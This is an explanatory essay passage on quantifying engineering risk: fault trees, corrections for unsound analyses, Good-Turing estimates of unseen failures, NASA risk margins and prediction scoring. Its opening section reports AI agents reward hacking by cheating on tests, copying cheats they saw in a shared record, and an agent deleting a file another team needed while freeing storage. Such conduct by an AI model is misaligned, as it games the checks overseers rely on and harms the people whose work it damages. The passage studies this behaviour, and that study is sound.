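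This mechanism needs a different remedy. Vaid added an AI reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the shared record still cheated. Warnings from honest agents worked better. In one experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after a second. A developer who knew only the general prediction might well have built the reviewer and left out the warnings.

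Amodei and colleagues did not try to predict where or how often reward hacking would happen, and later results suggest that would have been hard. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, cheating reached 30% on one problem when honest agents stayed silent, but on the next problem none of 3,055 agents cheated. In late 2026, Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the security company's public record of its own tests, showed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheating in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8% on the same test (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Complexity alone can't explain a gap that large between advanced models. Developers had also spent years trying to prevent reward hacking, and any success would make the forecast of a rising rate look worse than it was.

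Whether the prediction got even the kind of failure right depends on how broadly people define reward hacking. In one Gray Swan case that Faisal describes, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was using. Gray Swan counts this as reward hacking, but Amodei and colleagues would probably have called it a "negative side effect", which is a separate problem on their list. Their example was a robot that knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.

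Reward hacking also makes up a small share of what users complain about. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving. A language model labelled 6.0% of them as reward hacking, 43.4% as overeagerness and 43.1% as "other misalignment", though a report can have several labels. Nobody has verified the reports, and users probably notice a deleted file more easily than a faked test result.

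The prediction was also easier to make than it may now seem. Amodei and colleagues already knew of game-playing systems that exploited glitches, and of an automatically designed circuit that was supposed to keep time but instead picked up radio signals from a nearby computer, so they were extending a known pattern to more capable systems. They gave no rate or date, so nobody could score the prediction until other researchers had made it more precise. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) traces this work from a formal definition in 2022 to ImpossibleBench, which gives coding agents tests that contradict their instructions, so an agent can pass them all only by breaking a rule.

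Still, the general prediction was specific enough to guide research. Amodei and colleagues proposed leaving deliberate weaknesses in a system and watching whether it exploits them. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) puts detectable weaknesses into computer tasks to study whether written warnings can prevent even exploits they don't describe. If such warnings work, developers can get some protection without predicting the mechanism.

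### Allowing for a mistaken analysis

A calculated probability is correct only if the analysis behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for the chance that it isn't:

P(failure) = P(failure | sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | unsound) × P(unsound)

The vertical bar means "given that". For the two pumps, the fault tree gave a failure probability of 0.00108. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the analysis is unsound, and that in that case the pumps have a 2% chance of failing when needed. The total failure probability is 0.00108 × 0.95 + 0.02 × 0.05, or about 0.0020. This is nearly double the calculated figure, and about half of it comes from the possibility that the analysis is wrong.

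The correction matters more when the calculated probability is very small. An analyst who forgot about shared causes would have calculated 0.0001 for the pumps, and the same allowance would raise that to 0.0011. Ord and colleagues give the example of a report in which the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, the total is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

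*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) describes a more extreme case, in which a physicist put the probability of a black-hole disaster at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, below 10⁻⁴⁰. Whatever the real risk is, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the argument must be far larger than that.

The 5% is harder to justify than the arithmetic. Ord and colleagues collected error rates from other kinds of work:

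- Between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, according to one statistical model.
- Hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1–2% of the time when giving drugs.
- About 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors.
- Audits of spreadsheets in everyday use found errors in roughly 88%.

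These figures make 5% plausible, but none of them measures how often a safety analysis misses something that would change its conclusion. Many spreadsheet errors don't change the conclusion, and a safety analysis can be badly wrong without anyone retracting it. The organisation's own past analyses would be a better source. If it reviewed 40 of them after several years of operation and found that two had missed something that changed the conclusion, 5% would be a reasonable starting point. With so few cases, though, the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

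Ord and colleagues also suggest breaking the question into three parts: whether the underlying theory is adequate, whether the model built on it is adequate, and whether the calculations are correct. The Aloha accident involved a mistaken theory, and Boeing's battery analysis had an inadequate model. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because of a calculation error, a confusion over units. If an engineer gives the theory a 99% chance of being adequate, the model 97% and the calculations 99%, the chance that all three hold is 0.99 × 0.97 × 0.99, or about 95%.

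The 2% needs a source independent of the fault tree, such as how often backup systems of any design fail when needed. Both inputs are rough, so the engineer should try other values. With a 1% chance of unsoundness, the total for the pumps is 0.0013, and with a 20% chance it is 0.0049. Reporting 0.00108 to three digits would be misleading, because a reasonable change in one guess can change the total almost fourfold.

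Ord and colleagues point out that when a calculated probability is extremely low, almost any alternative is higher, so an unsound analysis is more likely to have understated the danger than overstated it. They accept that for risks in general, it could just as easily have done either.

A second analysis can reduce the doubt but not remove it. Suppose another team studies the pumps by a different method and reaches the same figure, and its analysis also has a 5% chance of being unsound. If the two teams' mistakes are independent, the chance that both analyses are unsound is 0.25%, and the total falls to 0.0011. But separate teams often make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did.

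### Estimating unlisted failures from past incidents

The Good-Turing rule, which Good credited to Turing, can partly quantify what an analysis misses. If a plant has recorded 40 incidents, and six kinds of incident have occurred exactly once, the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind is about 6 ÷ 40, or 15%.

Six of the 40 reports describe a kind of incident that appears in none of the other 39, so each would have surprised someone who had seen only the others. The rule assumes that the next incident is about as likely to be a surprise as one picked at random from the record.

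If the plant has 20 incidents a year, it should therefore expect about three incidents next year of kinds that aren't in the current record. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) states the main assumption, that the observations are independent and come from one unchanging distribution. A storm that causes six incidents in one night breaks this assumption, and so does a new machine.

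The plant also has to record every incident, including repeats. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas (2026) stress this when they apply the rule to software in *An Upper Bound on the Probability*. Software developers often keep one entry per defect, however many users encounter it. Every kind of defect then appears exactly once in the list, so the rule would give 100%.

The estimate is an upper bound only on average. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call it a conservative upper bound because some kinds seen once are common and turned up only once by chance. In their simulation of a program with 20 equally common defects and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29% and the true value averaged 28%, but the estimate was at least as high as the true value in only 53% of the runs. A developer who needs to be confident that the risk is below some limit should therefore add a margin to the estimate.

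With few incidents, the margin of error has to be wide. According to *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017), the rule's average squared error for n observations is about 0.61 ÷ n in the worst case. For 40 incidents, that is a typical error of about 12 percentage points, nearly as large as the 15% estimate itself. The rule can also give zero, if every kind of incident on record has happened at least twice, even though new kinds are still possible.

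The percentage also depends on how finely the plant sorts its incidents. If it separates worn bearings, blocked filters and loose wires instead of filing them all under "pump failure", many more kinds will appear only once, and the same 40 reports might give 35% instead of 15%. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, found a similar effect in data from wearable motion sensors. Sorting the data by activity alone gave 14 categories. Adding the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement gave 78, and a larger share of the data fell into categories with too few examples. A team should therefore state how finely it sorted its incidents along with the percentage.

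The rule gives no information about severity. The next new kind of incident could be anything from a misfiled form to a destroyed reactor. Pal and colleagues offer a version that weights each category by how much harm it could do, but anyone using it would have to guess the weight for a kind of failure nobody has seen.

### NASA's margins for unknown and underappreciated risks

Engineers routinely allow extra weight and money in case their estimates are too low. Benjamin and colleagues propose adding a similar margin to estimated accident probabilities to cover "unknown and underappreciated" risks. Their guidelines come largely from work on a NASA safety handbook.

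Benjamin and colleagues based the margin on reliability growth data and on the gap between total risk and known risk in earlier systems, including the shuttle, three families of rockets and nuclear reactors. Early failure rates were up to 12 times the mature rate in Duane's records and up to six times in US Army records. They attributed a factor of two to improvements in technology, and the remaining factors of about six and three to dangers that engineers had not understood at first.

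The table simplifies their guidelines. The left-hand column gives the extra risk to allow for, as a multiple of the known risk.

| Extra risk | Type of system | Main example |
|---|---|---|
| None | At least 125 uses of the same or an equivalent system, with risk no longer falling | The shuttle and older rockets after 125 flights |
| About 1 | New system using familiar technology, with little time pressure and safety ahead of cost | Early Delta flights |
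| About 2 | New technology, with either moderate time pressure or strong time pressure offset by good management | Early Atlas flights |
| About 4 | New technology under strong time pressure, with cost or schedule at least as important as safety | Early shuttle flights |
| Up to 9 | Technology well beyond past experience, under extreme time pressure | Early Molniya and Soyuz flights |

Suppose NASA will accept a 1 in 100 chance of losing a new spacecraft and its crew on an early flight. If the extra risk is about four times the known risk, the total is about five times the known risk, so engineers have to show that the known risk is below 1 in 500. The margin can shrink with experience, because engineers fix each cause of failure after it appears. For the rockets and the shuttle, the total risk in early flights typically halved after about 40 flights.

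These multipliers are rough because they are based on a handful of programmes, mostly in spaceflight, and the shuttle figures depend on hindsight. New technology, haste and poor management often occurred together, so we can't tell from the data how much each contributed. Benjamin and colleagues chose the categories to fit past systems, and nobody has yet tested them on a large set of new systems.

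A multiplier also can't correct an unrealistic estimate. NASA's managers put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000 per flight. Ten times that is 1 in 10,000, still far below the actual loss rate of 1 in 68. Benjamin and colleagues therefore require a full analysis whose results are consistent with experience of similar systems. Ord's formula protects better against a figure that is far too low, because its allowance for error doesn't shrink along with the calculated risk. For the two pumps the methods happen to agree closely, since an extra risk equal to the known risk gives a total of 0.0022. An engineer should normally use only one of them, because applying both would count some of the same errors twice.

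### Keeping a record that can be scored

A team can replace some of these borrowed figures with its own if it writes down predictions and checks them later. Each entry needs a date, a probability, a deadline and a rule for deciding whether the prediction came true. One entry should cover failures that the other entries don't. The table shows what a team might write in January about the two pumps, and what it might find at the end of the year.

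| Prediction for this year | Probability | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump A fails at least one monthly test | 11% | No change of oil or parts | Yes, in August |
| Both pumps fail the same monthly test | 1.3% | Different crews maintain them | No |
| Water reaches the pump room floor | 10% | The cable duct is sealed | No |
| The next incident matches nothing on the list | 15% | No new equipment | Yes, a jammed door delayed an operator |

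The first two probabilities follow from the fault tree, so the record tests the same numbers the safety case relies on. The 15% comes from the Good-Turing rule, and the team could lower it by adding plausible failures that haven't happened yet to the list. Incident records are a better starting point than intuition, which misled the students with the pruned fault tree.

A team that writes down its assumptions can tell when to revisit a prediction. If a contractor starts servicing both pumps, for example, the 1.3% no longer applies. In *Assumption Management in Complex Human Spaceflight*, Mistry argues that NASA should make managing assumptions a formal part of safety work. At Oroville, an entry reading "the hillside is solid rock", with a note of who had checked it and where they had drilled, might have exposed how little evidence there was.

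The Brier score is a common way to score such predictions. It is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. The 11% prediction scores (0.11 − 1)² = 0.79 because pump A failed a test. It would have scored 0.01 if the pump had passed every test. Over many predictions, a team gets the best average score by stating the probabilities it believes.

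The team can learn little about its calibration from a single result, so it also has to group similar predictions. Suppose it makes 50 predictions at 10% each, and ten come true instead of the expected five. The team has probably understated the danger, because a well-calibrated team would see ten or more only about 2% of the time, assuming the events are independent. The team can check the "not listed" entry in the same way. If it gives that entry 15%, about three of the next 20 incidents should match nothing on the list. If eight do, the team needs to search more widely.

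The Brier score is useful only for events that happen fairly often, because it barely distinguishes a prediction of 1 in 100 from one of 1 in 100,000. A team can use it to check its predictions of failed tests, leaks and late repairs, but not its estimates of meltdowns. A team that is badly wrong about leaks has little reason to trust its figure for a meltdown, though good calibration on common events doesn't guarantee good calibration on disasters.

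After an incident, someone who didn't write the predictions should decide whether any of them matched, and at which level. The team should also record which predicted failures it took steps to prevent, so that nobody later mistakes those predictions for false alarms.

### Does uncertainty excuse doing nothing?

A manager who doesn't want to pay for a repair can use this doubt as an excuse to delay it, arguing that the analysis may be unsound and the list is incomplete. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* is about cases where doubt is instead a reason not to go ahead.

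The best reply is that doing nothing is also a choice, with its own risks. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) makes this point about the engineers who opposed the launch of *Challenger*. They had no large statistical trials to support them, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch. People who can't avoid a decision have to use rough probabilities because they have nothing better.

Rough probabilities are often good enough. Suppose the plant needs its backup pumps once every ten years, and losing all cooling would cost $10 billion. Moving one pump to another room costs $2 million and lowers the calculated failure probability from 0.00108 to 0.00059. If the analysis has a 5% chance of being unsound, in which case the move does no good, the move still saves an average of about $470,000 a year. If the chance is 20%, it saves about $390,000. Either way, the move pays for itself in about four or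 five years, so the manager can approve it without settling how reliable the analysis is.

Doubt about the analysis strengthens the case for protection that works whatever the cause of failure, so a manager who takes uncertainty seriously should be willing to pay more for it. For example, a separate water supply that halved the total risk, including the part from an unsound analysis, would save about $1 million a year.

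The opposite mistake is to let any imaginable disaster justify any precaution. *Big Bang, Low Bar* discusses this objection as "Pascal's mugging", in which someone demands action against a tiny risk by claiming the harm would be enormous. Ord and colleagues limit their correction to cases where the stakes are very high, and note that an extra one in a million chance of a house fire isn't worth the trouble. Precautions can also cause accidents, as the zirconium safety feature did in the Fermi reactor. Anyone demanding a precaution should have to justify the probability they give for the disaster and count the risks of the precaution itself.

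A team can also prevent long delays by deciding in advance what would make it act. It might agree to move the pump if either pump fails two tests in a year, or if nobody has confirmed by June that the duct is sealed. Without a deadline, engineers may still be studying the problem when the failure happens, as the forensic team thought likely at Oroville.
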